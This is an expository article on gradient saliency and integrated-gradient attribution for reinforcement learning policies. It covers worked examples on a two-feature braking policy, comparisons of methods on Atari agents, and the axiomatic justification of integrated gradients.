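# Gradient and integrated-gradient attribution for sequential decision policies, and whether it shows causes

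## What does it mean to attribute an agent's action to its inputs?

Feature attribution methods aim to explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed to that output. When the model controls an agent, such as a program that plays a video game or drives a car, the output is usually the probability of an action, computed anew at every step. Two widely used methods are gradient saliency, which takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input, and integrated gradients, which averages such derivatives along a path from a reference input to the actual input. People often read the scores as causes, concluding for example that the agent braked because of a feature with a high score. Whether the scores support that reading depends on what "because of" means.

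### The agent and its policy

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error, distinguishes states from observations. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory text, defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment and an observation as a partial description that may leave things out. For example, a patch of ice around the next bend is part of the state but doesn't appear in a car's camera image, which is an observation. Published formulas often use s for both, but the agent receives only the observation, so an attribution method can give scores only to what the observation contains.

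At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). The return is the total reward along a trajectory, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The policy is the function that turns an observation x into probabilities over actions, written π(a|x). In current systems it is usually a neural network. When the agent has a finite list of actions, the last layer of the network outputs one unnormalised score per action, the logit z_a, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

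π(a|x) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The sum runs over all the actions. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so only the differences between logits count. With two actions, a single difference z settles everything, and the formula shrinks to 1/(1 + e^−z). (For continuous actions such as motor torques, the network commonly outputs the mean of a bell curve from which the agent draws its action.)

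The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state multiplied, at each step, by the policy's probability for the action taken and the environment's probability for the state that followed. An ordinary attribution method applies to only one of these factors, the action probability π(a|x) at a single step.

Many agents also estimate future return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

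Attributions for different outputs, such as an action's probability and its Q-value, can give different answers. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate an agent's behaviour from its outcomes and from predictions of those outcomes. Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, so the sign influences behaviour. But turning left leads to the destination by a route of equal length, so the sign doesn't influence the distance travelled. The mileage printed on the sign helps predict the length of the trip, even if the car never uses it. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example of a policy that waters crops. Pests reduce the harvest, and therefore the Q-value,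 but don't affect how much water the policy releases. An attribution for an action therefore needs π(a|x), or the logit behind it, as its output, because scores for a Q-value may be nonzero for inputs that don't affect the action.

### One heatmap, three questions

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting one prediction into contributions from the features. The result is one number per feature. When the input is an image, the numbers can be displayed as a heatmap in the shape of the image, commonly with red for pixels that push the output up and blue for pixels that push it down.

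Suppose a car brakes, and the heatmap for "brake" is bright red over a pedestrian. One reader takes this to mean that slightly changing those pixels would noticeably change the probability of braking. Another takes it to mean that the car would probably have kept going if those pixels had shown empty road. A third concludes that the car braked because a person was standing in the street. The first claim is about a tiny change in the input, the second is about a different input, and the third is about a fact in the world, so any of them can be true while the others are false.

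Even in a linear model, the input with the largest effect per unit may not contribute most to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times investment A plus 10 times investment B. An extra dollar in B adds almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in A, so B has the higher local sensitivity, meaning that the output responds more to very small changes in B around its actual value. But if the investor puts $100,000 into A and $1,000 into B, A contributes $105,000 and B contributes $10,000, compared with investing nothing. Both rankings are correct. The investor would use the sensitivities to decide where to put another dollar and the contributions to see where the money came from.

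Asking what the output would have been if a feature had been different also requires specifying how the feature would differ. Beechey and colleagues return to the road sign, which has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, and compare two cars. The direction-only car follows the arrow if it can see it and otherwise picks a turn at random. The either-clue car turns right if it sees the arrow or the distance, and picks at random if it sees neither. Both cars always turn right when they can see the full sign.

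Beechey and colleagues divide the credit using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what each feature adds over every order in which the features could become known. For the direction-only car, the arrow raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1 whether it comes first or last, so the arrow scores 0.5 and the distance scores 0. For the either-clue car, whichever clue comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.25. The two cars behave identically at this junction but get different attributions because the scores depend on what each car would do with part of the sign missing. A real policy typically has no defined behaviour for a missing input. Filling the gap with a placeholder such as zero does not fix this by itself, because ordinary training doesn't teach the network to treat a zero as "unknown".

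Facts about the game world affect an agent's action only through the pixels it sees, so they are one step further from the action. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes this chain for an agent that plays a video game. The game keeps a hidden state with the positions of all the objects, which it renders as pixels. The network turns the pixels into logits, and the logits determine the action. Methods that blur or mask part of the screen change the pixels but leave the hidden state as it was. The altered picture may be one that the game could never draw, and the network's output on it may mean little. A pixel heatmap can suggest which objects to test, but finding out whether the ball's position led to the move requires moving the ball in the game and letting the game redraw the screen.

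### Interventions and effects

Causal inference has exact terms for these differences. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) follow Judea Pearl in distinguishing three levels of question. Seeing concerns what an observation tells us about the underlying state. Doing concerns what happens if I act, for example whether my vehicle will avoid an accident if I brake hard. Imagining concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the accident would have occurred without the hard brake. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the same levels to research on the internals of language models, and stress that evidence from one level does not justify claims at the next level up.

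A structural causal model is the object in which all three kinds of question have definite answers. It consists of

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables inside the model;
- a function for each inside variable, which computes its value from other inside variables and from the background;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function that normally determines X with the fixed value x and leaves all the other functions unchanged.

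Medical treatment is a good example because doctors do not assign drugs at random. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments, in which recovery depends on age. With one choice of numbers for their model, the youngest 40% of patients would recover on the better treatment and the youngest 30% on the worse one. But the doctors give the better treatment only to the oldest fifth. None of those patients recover, while 37.5% of the others do, so the better treatment looks useless in the clinic's records. Intervening to give everyone the same treatment would show the true recovery rates, 40% for the better treatment and 30% for the worse one.

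Now let the treatment have a side effect. In Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own influence on the disease. The total effect of the drug is the change in recovery when we set the drug by intervention and let patients take whatever aspirin they then take. The direct effect is the change in recovery when we set the drug and also hold aspirin at a fixed amount z:

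total effect = E[recovery | do(drug)] − E[recovery | do(no drug)]

direct effect at z = E[recovery | do(drug, aspirin = z)] − E[recovery | do(no drug, aspirin = z)]

Here E is the average over patients. A health service that wants to know how much the drug helps, given people's existing habits, needs the total effect. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin during treatment needs the direct effect both with and without aspirin.

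The direct effect can depend on the amount z. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect on this patient if aspirin is held at zero, but it works if aspirin is held at a normal dose. In a linear model, the direct effect is the same wherever we hold the other variables, but in a nonlinear model, such as almost any neural network, it generally depends on where we hold them. For a policy, the feature under study corresponds to the drug, the other input features to the aspirin, and the probability of the action to recovery. The direct effect of a feature is then the effect of changing it with all the other features held fixed. Its total effect also includes the effects of any changes it causes in the other features.

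### The braking policy

A policy with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. The braking policy controls a car that can either brake or go. Its features are the proximity of an obstacle, x1, and the car's speed, x2. Both run from 0 to 1, with x1 = 0 for a clear road and x1 = 1 for an obstacle right in front of the car. The logit of "brake" over "go" is

z = 6·min(2·x1, 1) + 2·x2 − 3

and, since there are only two actions,

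π(brake) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The logit rises linearly with speed, by up to 2. Proximity adds up to 6, the cap set by the minimum in the formula. It reaches that cap at x1 = 0.5, so an obstacle any closer adds nothing more. The constant −3 makes "go" the likely action on a clear road.

Suppose the car is travelling at half speed towards a near obstacle, so x = (0.9, 0.5). Twice 0.9 is 1.8, which is capped at 1, so z = 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 and π(brake) = 0.982. If the proximity feature is set to 0 and the speed stays at 0.5, the logit becomes z = 0 + 1 − 3 = −2 and π(brake) drops to 0.119. This drop of 0.863 is the direct effect of do(x1 = 0) on the probability of braking.

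## How does a gradient score the inputs of a policy?

The drop of 0.863 in the braking policy came from changing one feature by a large amount and rerunning the policy. Gradient saliency instead scores each feature by a partial derivative, the output's rate of change when only that feature changes slightly. A single computation gives the derivatives for every feature, which matters when an observation has tens of thousands of features. Perturbation methods must rerun the network for each feature or patch they alter, and Ancona and colleagues report that this can take hours for one image.

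### Backpropagation down to the input

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which computes how a small change in each weight would change the training error. Gradient saliency runs the same procedure on a trained network, but holds the weights fixed and computes derivatives with respect to the inputs.

The braking policy can serve as a tiny network. Its cap on proximity is equivalent to one rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a unit that passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. With h = max(0, 1 − 2·x1), the logit of "brake" over "go" becomes

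z = 3 − 6·h + 2·x2

which agrees with the earlier formula everywhere. At x = (0.9, 0.5), the computation has four steps.

1. The forward pass computes the output and stores the values along the way. The ReLU receives 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and outputs h = 0, so z = 4 as before.
2. Someone has to choose one number to differentiate, because a network with several outputs has a separate gradient for each. Here it is the logit z.
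3. The backward pass applies the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes along the path from a feature to the output. Speed has a direct path with slope 2. The path from proximity has slopes −2 into the ReLU, 0 through it (its input is negative) and −6 from there to the logit, and their product is 0.
4. The scores go into a heatmap, either with their signs or as absolute values.

The gradient is ∂z/∂x = (0, 2). Proximity scores zero because the obstacle is already past the point where the cap begins. At x1 = 0.3, the ReLU would be active and the same path would give (−2)·1·(−6) = 12.

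In a real network, many paths connect each input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and its units' slopes, and the derivative is the sum of these products, as Ancona and colleagues explain. The backward pass computes this sum one layer at a time, without listing the paths.

The method became popular through image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, which scores a class by a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The researchers took the absolute values of these derivatives and, for colour images, kept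 the largest value across each pixel's colour channels. To test whether the resulting maps showed where objects were, they used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their network, trained only on image labels, had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on locations.

Taking the absolute value of a gradient discards whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the output. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that this gave clearer maps for photographs. They suggested that this is because a dark ball on a bright background can have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, though both are evidence of a ball. The sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset. Video games are probably closer to the digits, since a game usually draws the same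 object in the same colours. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the scores at about the 99th percentile before colouring the map, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest almost black.

### From logits to probabilities

Each action's probability depends on all the logits. Its derivative is easiest to find from the logarithm of the softmax:

log π_a = z_a − log Σ_b exp(z_b)

Differentiating the last term gives Σ_b exp(z_b)·(∂z_b/∂x) divided by Σ_b exp(z_b). Since exp(z_b) over that sum is just π_b, the term turns into an average of the logit gradients, weighted by the action probabilities:

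∂ log π_a/∂x = ∂z_a/∂x − Σ_b π_b ∂z_b/∂x

The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so multiplying by π_a gives the gradient of the probability:

∂π_a/∂x = π_a (∂z_a/∂x − Σ_b π_b ∂z_b/∂x)

A feature therefore gets a positive score only if it raises the logit of action a faster than it raises the weighted average. The logit gradient ∂z_a/∂x does not include this comparison.

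The gradient of an action's logit and the gradient of its probability can have opposite signs. Suppose a game-playing agent goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.4 and fires with probability 0.1, and that the gradients of the three logits with respect to some feature are 1, 3 and 0. The logit gradient for "left" is positive, but the probability-weighted average of the three gradients is 0.5·1 + 0.4·3 + 0.1·0 = 1.7, so the gradient of the probability of "left" is 0.5·(1 − 1.7) = −0.35. Increasing the feature makes "left" less likely because it raises the logit for "right" faster.

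A feature that raises every logit equally may have a large logit gradient but has no effect on the agent's behaviour. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point this out for classifiers in *Not Just A Black Box*. They propose keeping the logit as the output but subtracting from each feature's weights their plain average over the classes. This leaves the softmax output unchanged and gives a score of zero to a feature that raises all logits equally. They prefer the logit to the probability because scores for a probability shrink when the network is confident.

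The braking policy shows this shrinkage. If the logit of "go" is 0 and that of "brake" is z, the formula reduces to π(1 − π)·∂z/∂x, which at (0.9, 0.5) is 0.0177·(0, 2) = (0, 0.035). The gradient predicts that increasing speed by 0.1 will raise the probability of braking by 0.0035, and the actual rise is 0.0032. With two actions, the gradients of the probability and the logit difference always rank the features in the same order, because they differ only by a factor that is the same for every feature. With three or more actions, the ranking for a probability can differ from the ranking for any single logit.

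When Simonyan and colleagues searched for an image that a network would score highly as, say, a dog, they maximised the logit rather than the probability, because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. That dependence on other scores is less of a drawback for a policy, since an agent's choice depends on the other actions too. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) nevertheless used a perturbation method to measure changes in the logits, because this gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. Sharper maps are easier to read, but their sharpness has no bearing on whether the logit or the probability is the right output for the viewer's question.

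### Which output to differentiate

| Output | What a positive score means for a feature |
|---|---|
| Logit z_a | Raising the feature raises the action's own score, whatever happens to the other scores |
| Probability π_a | Raising it makes the action more likely |
| Log-probability log π_a | The same, measured as a proportion of the current probability |
| Logit difference z_a − z_b | Raising it favours action a over action b |
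| Q-value Q(x, a) | Raising it raises the return that the network predicts if the agent takes action a |
| State value V(x) | Raising it raises the return that the network predicts from here on |
| Mean μ(x) of a continuous action | Raising it shifts the typical action upwards, such as towards more torque |

At a single step, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability give the same heatmap up to scale, because they differ only by the factor π_a. The scale matters when comparing steps or actions. At (0.9, 0.5), the braking policy's probability of "go" is only 0.018. The gradient of that probability with respect to speed is −0.035, while the gradient of its log-probability is −1.96, so going faster lowers the probability only slightly in absolute terms but by a large proportion.

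A logit difference suits a question with a named alternative, such as why the car braked instead of swerving. It equals log(π_a/π_b), so its gradient shows only what shifts the odds between those two actions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* that attributing the chosen action's output, before or after the softmax, cannot explain why the agent preferred it to the others. This is true of a single logit or Q-value. A probability gradient does include the alternatives, but it averages over them, so it doesn't show which alternative a feature counted against. Chen and colleagues instead compute attributions for every action and label each feature with the action for which it scores highest. In Pac-Man, for example, they would expect food north of the agent to favour going north.

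For continuous actions, it is usually better to differentiate the mean than the log-probability of the action taken. If the agent draws its action u from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and fixed standard deviation σ, the gradient of the log-density is ((u − μ)/σ²)·∂μ/∂x. If a controller executes the mean, u = μ and every feature scores zero, however strongly that feature affects the action. An agent with several continuous actions needs a separate map for each. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated arm with 26 muscles, and therefore 26 means at every step.

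Value outputs came into play early, because many of the first deep agents had no softmax policy at all. A deep Q-network estimates a Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the last part of such a network into two streams. One estimates the state value V. The other estimates the advantage A of each action, which is its Q-value minus the state value. The network then recombines them, subtracting the average advantage over the actions:

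Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average over b of A(s, b)

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" applied the saliency method of Simonyan and colleagues to an agent's video input, in one of the method's earliest uses on a deep reinforcement learning agent. To see what the network's value and advantage streams each responded to, the paper computed the absolute gradients of the state value V and of the best action's advantage with respect to the input frames. (Publications often call these Jacobian maps, after the matrix of partial derivatives of several outputs.) In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the displayed score. The advantage map was nearly empty when no car was close but showed large gradients when one was immediately ahead.

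The difference makes sense for the game, since steering matters little on an empty road. But the published illustration shows only two moments from one game, and viewers judge the fit by eye. The advantage stream also has a problem similar to the one with logits. The network subtracts the average advantage, so adding the same amount to every advantage changes no Q-value. The gradient of a raw advantage can therefore reflect changes that don't affect behaviour. The gradient of the advantage minus the average avoids this problem.

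The gradient map for a single Q-value can also mislead because it may mostly reflect how well the game is going, and differ little from the map for another action. In the submarine game Seaquest, Wang, Schaul and colleagues found that the Q-values of a trained agent's best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. Subtracting one Q-value from the other before taking the gradient removes the part they share.

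The same comparison is possible for agents that learn a policy and a value together. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) shows the absolute gradients of both outputs for an agent in a shooting game, and both maps centre on the monster. Beylier and colleagues instead differentiate the last hidden layer, which feeds both the policy and the value in two of the four types of agent they compare. This lets them use the same method for all four types, but the resulting map reflects all the information available for choosing an action, including any that is used only to predict the return.

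### Gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Gradient times input multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. For the braking policy's logit it gives (0.9·0, 0.5·2) = (0, 1). The score for speed is exactly right, since setting speed to zero lowers z from 4 to 3, but proximity scores 0 even though setting it to zero lowers z by 6. The product also depends on what zero encodes. Smilkov and colleagues note that if zero encodes black, a black ball on a white background can never appear in the map, even if the network recognises it perfectly. Inverting the colours and adjusting the network to match would make the ball visible and hide the background. The maps look sharper than plain gradient maps, but some of that sharpness may come from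 the input image itself.

SmoothGrad addresses the speckled look of gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by an amount too small for a person to notice and plotted the derivative with respect to one pixel along the way. It fluctuated sharply, although the classifier's answer stayed correct throughout. They therefore average the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

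SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_i ∂S/∂x evaluated at x + ε_i, with ε_i drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here S is the chosen output. *SmoothGrad* found that noise of 10% to 20% of the input's range gave the best-looking maps, and that more than about 50 samples brought little visible improvement. It judged the maps by eye because it had no ground truth. Averaging also makes the score describe a neighbourhood of the input instead of a single point. With 20% noise on the braking policy at (0.9, 0.5), about 2% of the samples have x1 below 0.5, where the slope is 12, so the score of proximity for the logit rises from 0 to about 0.27. But 31% of the samples have x1 above 1, which is impossible because an x1 of 1 already means the obstacle is right in front of the car. *AdaptGrad (2024)* criticises SmoothGrad for such out-of-range samples and attributes part of the remaining noise in its maps to them.

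*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. The method is designed for convolutional networks, whose layers produce grids of activations called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. It takes the gradient of a class's logit with respect to each feature map A^k, usually in the last convolutional layer, and averages it over the grid to get a weight α_k. The heatmap is ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k), enlarged to the size of the image. The ReLU keeps only regions that count in favour of the class. On a standard localisation test, boxes drawn from the heatmap were wrong for 56.5% of images, against 61.1% for boxes drawn from pixel gradients. For an agent, an action's logit can replace the class's logit, but the heatmap is coarse. The last convolutional layer of the usual Atari network has a grid of only 7 by 7 for a screen of 84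 by 84 pixels, so each cell spans about 12 pixels each way, far more than the ball in Pong.

### Stacked frames and a comparison on Atari agents

A single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so Atari agents commonly receive several recent frames stacked into one observation. Beylier and colleagues use four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so the observation has 28,224 numbers and the gradient gives one score for each. Each pixel position therefore has four scores, one per frame, and drawing a single heatmap means combining them or leaving some out.

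Adding the gradients from different frames can hide the policy's dependence on motion. Suppose a logit depends on the ball's speed, computed as w times the difference between its position in the newest frame and in the one before. The gradients with respect to the two positions are w and −w, which sum to zero even though the policy responds to the ball. Their absolute values sum to 2|w|. Showing only the newest frame avoids the cancellation but hides that the logit depends on motion. Each frame also moves through the stack, so it gets a new attribution score at each step until it drops out.

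Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro compared six gradient methods on Breakout and Seaquest in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). Their four agents were a duelling Q-network, a recurrent Q-network with attention, and two agents that learn both a policy and a value, one of them recurrent. Besides plain gradients and Grad-CAM, they tested guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. The other three methods combined guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, and two of these combinations were new.

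Plain gradients were very noisy for all the agents, and Rosynski and colleagues considered them poorly suited to debugging. Guided backpropagation gave the most stable maps and highlighted most of the objects in both games. However, its backward pass discards negative values, so the result is no longer the derivative of the agent's output, and a high score doesn't imply that the policy is sensitive to that pixel. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image and reveals little about what the network has learned. The team thought this did not apply to their agents, mainly because the maps marked whole game objects and differed between well and badly trained agents.

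Their best evidence that the maps are useful is that the maps led them to two programming errors. While they were building the attention agent, it already scored more than 3,000 points in Seaquest, and its score gave no sign of a fault. But the maps for its value stream were strong and chaotic, unlike those for its advantage stream. They investigated and confirmed in the code that a layer was wrongly connected and that the streams were merged incorrectly. In another agent, guided backpropagation marked fish at the submarine's own depth much more strongly than fish elsewhere. They took this to mean that the agent had memorised a routine, and predicted that it would cope badly if the fish swam differently.

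Grad-CAM worked less well in their experiments than it had on photographs. It missed the oxygen bar and the rescued divers in Seaquest, and it worked best on the first convolutional layer, where the grid is finest. That layer has already combined the stacked frames, so its map of Breakout shows a trail of the ball's earlier positions. They also found no visible link between the highlighted objects and the action taken, though they had expected the map for an action to emphasise, for example, the fish that the submarine was about to flee. They suggested that averaging over the feature maps might obscure the differences. For the Q-networks, the choice of output may also contribute, because the Q-values of different actions differ little in Seaquest.

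More recently, Beylier and colleagues measured the noise instead of judging it by eye. They tested the gradient and SmoothGrad on 150 agents trained on three versions of a custom Pong game, and each method placed more than 60% of its saliency on the background. But the background fills most of the screen, so we can't tell from this share alone whether a pixel on the ball scores higher than a pixel of empty court.

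## How do integrated gradients divide up an action's probability?

At (0.9, 0.5), the gradient of the braking policy gives proximity a score of zero, although clearing the road would lower the probability of braking by 0.863. Integrated gradients (IG) avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along the path between a baseline, such as a clear road, and the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan first described the method in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) and gave it its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

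### Distance times average slope

Let F be the chosen output, x the actual input and x' the baseline. The IG score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x' + α(x − x') moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The integral is the average of the partial derivative along that line, and the factor in front of it is how far the feature moves from its baseline value. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into these two factors. A score can be low because the feature barely differs from its baseline value or because the output barely responds to the feature along the line.

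For the braking policy, the baseline is (0, 0), a stationary car on a clear road. The points on the line from there to the input (0.9, 0.5) are (0.9α, 0.5α), with α running from 0 to 1. The logit's slope with respect to proximity is 12 until x1 reaches 0.5, at α = 5/9, and 0 after that. The average slope is therefore 12 · 5/9 ≈ 6.67, and multiplying it by the change in proximity, 0.9, gives proximity a score of 6. The slope for speed is 2 throughout, so speed scores 0.5 · 2 = 1. The scores (6, 1) sum to 7, the amount the logit rises from −3 at the baseline to 4 at the input.

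For the probability of braking, each slope is also multiplied by π(1 − π), which changes along the line. The scores are (0.846, 0.088). Before rounding, they sum to 0.935, the difference between the braking probability at the input (0.982) and at the baseline (0.047).

Speed gets 14% of the total on the logit but only 9% on the probability. Four ninths of its contribution to the logit comes after proximity has reached its cap, when the car is already about 97% likely to brake and a higher logit hardly changes that. So with IG, unlike with plain gradients, using the probability instead of the logit difference can change the features' relative scores even when there are only two actions. Anyone reporting IG for a policy therefore needs to state which output they used.

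### Why the scores add up

Completeness, the property that the scores sum to F(x) − F(x'), takes three lines to prove. Write g(α) = F(x' + α(x − x')) for the output along the line. By the chain rule,

g'(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) · ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i

When we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x') by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the right side becomes the sum of the IG scores.

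This works if F is smooth, but ReLU networks have kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness when F is Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a limit on how steep it can be, and has a derivative at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet the Lipschitz condition.

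The braking policy's path crosses a kink only once, which does no harm, but a path can also run along a kink. For example, a car might react to the closer of two obstacles, one on the left and one on the right, so that its logit depends on max(x1, x2). On the line from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.8), the obstacles are always equally close, and the partial derivatives don't exist. Near this line, the scores jump. The right obstacle gets all the credit at (0.80, 0.81), and the left one gets it all at (0.81, 0.80). Two consecutive frames could produce opposite maps even though the car does practically the same thing in both. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) show in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that for networks with ReLU or max functions, there may be no limit on how fast IG scores change with the input.

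A policy's action probabilities sum to 1 at every point on the line, so their gradients sum to zero. Each feature's IG scores therefore also sum to zero across the actions. For example, proximity scores 0.846 for "brake" and −0.846 for "go".

Completeness fixes the total but not how the features share it. The same proof works for any smooth enough route from the baseline to the input, and different routes can split the total differently. For the braking probability, one could raise proximity first and speed afterwards, or the other way round:

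| Route from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.5) | Proximity | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity first, then speed | 0.905 | 0.029 |
| Speed first, then proximity | 0.863 | 0.072 |
| Straight line (IG) | 0.846 | 0.088 |

On the logit, all three routes give (6, 1), because neither feature's slope depends on the other's value. The softmax makes each feature's slope on the probability depend on the other's value. Speed gets its largest attribution on the straight line, because it is still increasing when the probability is changing fastest.

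### The axioms and their origin in cost sharing

Sundararajan and colleagues at first tested IG empirically. In 2016 they blacked out the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels, about 10% of the picture, in 150 images. The classifier's score fell further when IG had picked the pixels than when plain gradients had. However, a photograph with thousands of blackened pixels looks unlike anything in the training data, and the score might fall for that reason alone. They concluded that no test they could think of would separate a bad attribution method from a bad model or from side effects of altering the image. So in 2017 they argued from axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have:

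- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in just one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- **Completeness:** the scores sum to F(x) − F(x').
- **Dummy:** a feature on which the function doesn't depend scores zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their scores.
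- **Symmetry preservation:** if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as proximity's zero at (0.9, 0.5) shows. Some methods that do use a baseline fail implementation invariance. One is DeepLIFT, which replaces each unit's slope with the ratio of its total change in output to its total change in input and then multiplies these ratios backwards through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks to show the problem:

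f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The functions f and g are equal for every input. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, because its ratios depend on where the programmer put the −1. If f and g were policies, they would behave identically in every situation but get different explanations from DeepLIFT.

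Because IG is linear, its scores for the logit difference z_a − z_b are the scores for z_a minus the scores for z_b. One set of scores per action is therefore enough to explain the preference for any action over any other.

The formula comes from economics. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published it in 1974, and economists use it to divide the cost of a joint project. For example, several towns might share a waterworks, with F giving the cost of meeting their demands. As all the demands grow in proportion from zero to their actual levels, each town pays the current marginal cost of every extra unit it demands. These charges add up to the total cost. In IG, features take the place of towns, and the baseline takes the place of zero demand.

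### Is IG the only method that satisfies the axioms?

To justify the straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues first used a theorem from the cost-sharing literature to show that path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input, are the only ones that satisfy the axioms of implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and dummy. They then offered a proof that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

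They allowed one exception, for methods that average over several routes. One of these, the Shapley–Shubik method, gives the Shapley values of features that switch one at a time from their baseline values to their actual ones. For the braking probability, it averages the first two rows of the table above, giving (0.884, 0.051). IG and Shapley–Shubik can disagree far more than they do here. For F = min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives x1 the full credit of 1 because x1 is the smaller value all along the straight line, while Shapley–Shubik gives each feature a half. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

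Both steps have gaps. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the borrowed theorem relies on properties of costs that don't hold for neural networks. Extra demand never lowers a total cost, and no participant gets a negative charge, but raising a feature can lower an action's probability. They construct a method whose path doubles back on itself. It satisfies all the axioms in the first step but can give a negative score to a feature that only ever raises the output. To fix this, they add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. Even then, the theorem allows any average over paths that don't double back, which includes Shapley–Shubik as well as IG.

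Lerma and Lucas dispute the second step. Symmetry preservation applies only to features that share both a starting value and an ending value. If one feature moves from 0 to 0.9 and another from 0 to 0.5, the axiom does not constrain the path. They give a rule that bends the path only in such cases. They admit that the rule is artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line without a better alternative.

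Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close the gap by adding an axiom, affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature is converted to other units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Plain gradients violate this axiom because a slope per degree depends on the size of the degree. Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, IG is the only one that satisfies both affine scale invariance and symmetry preservation.

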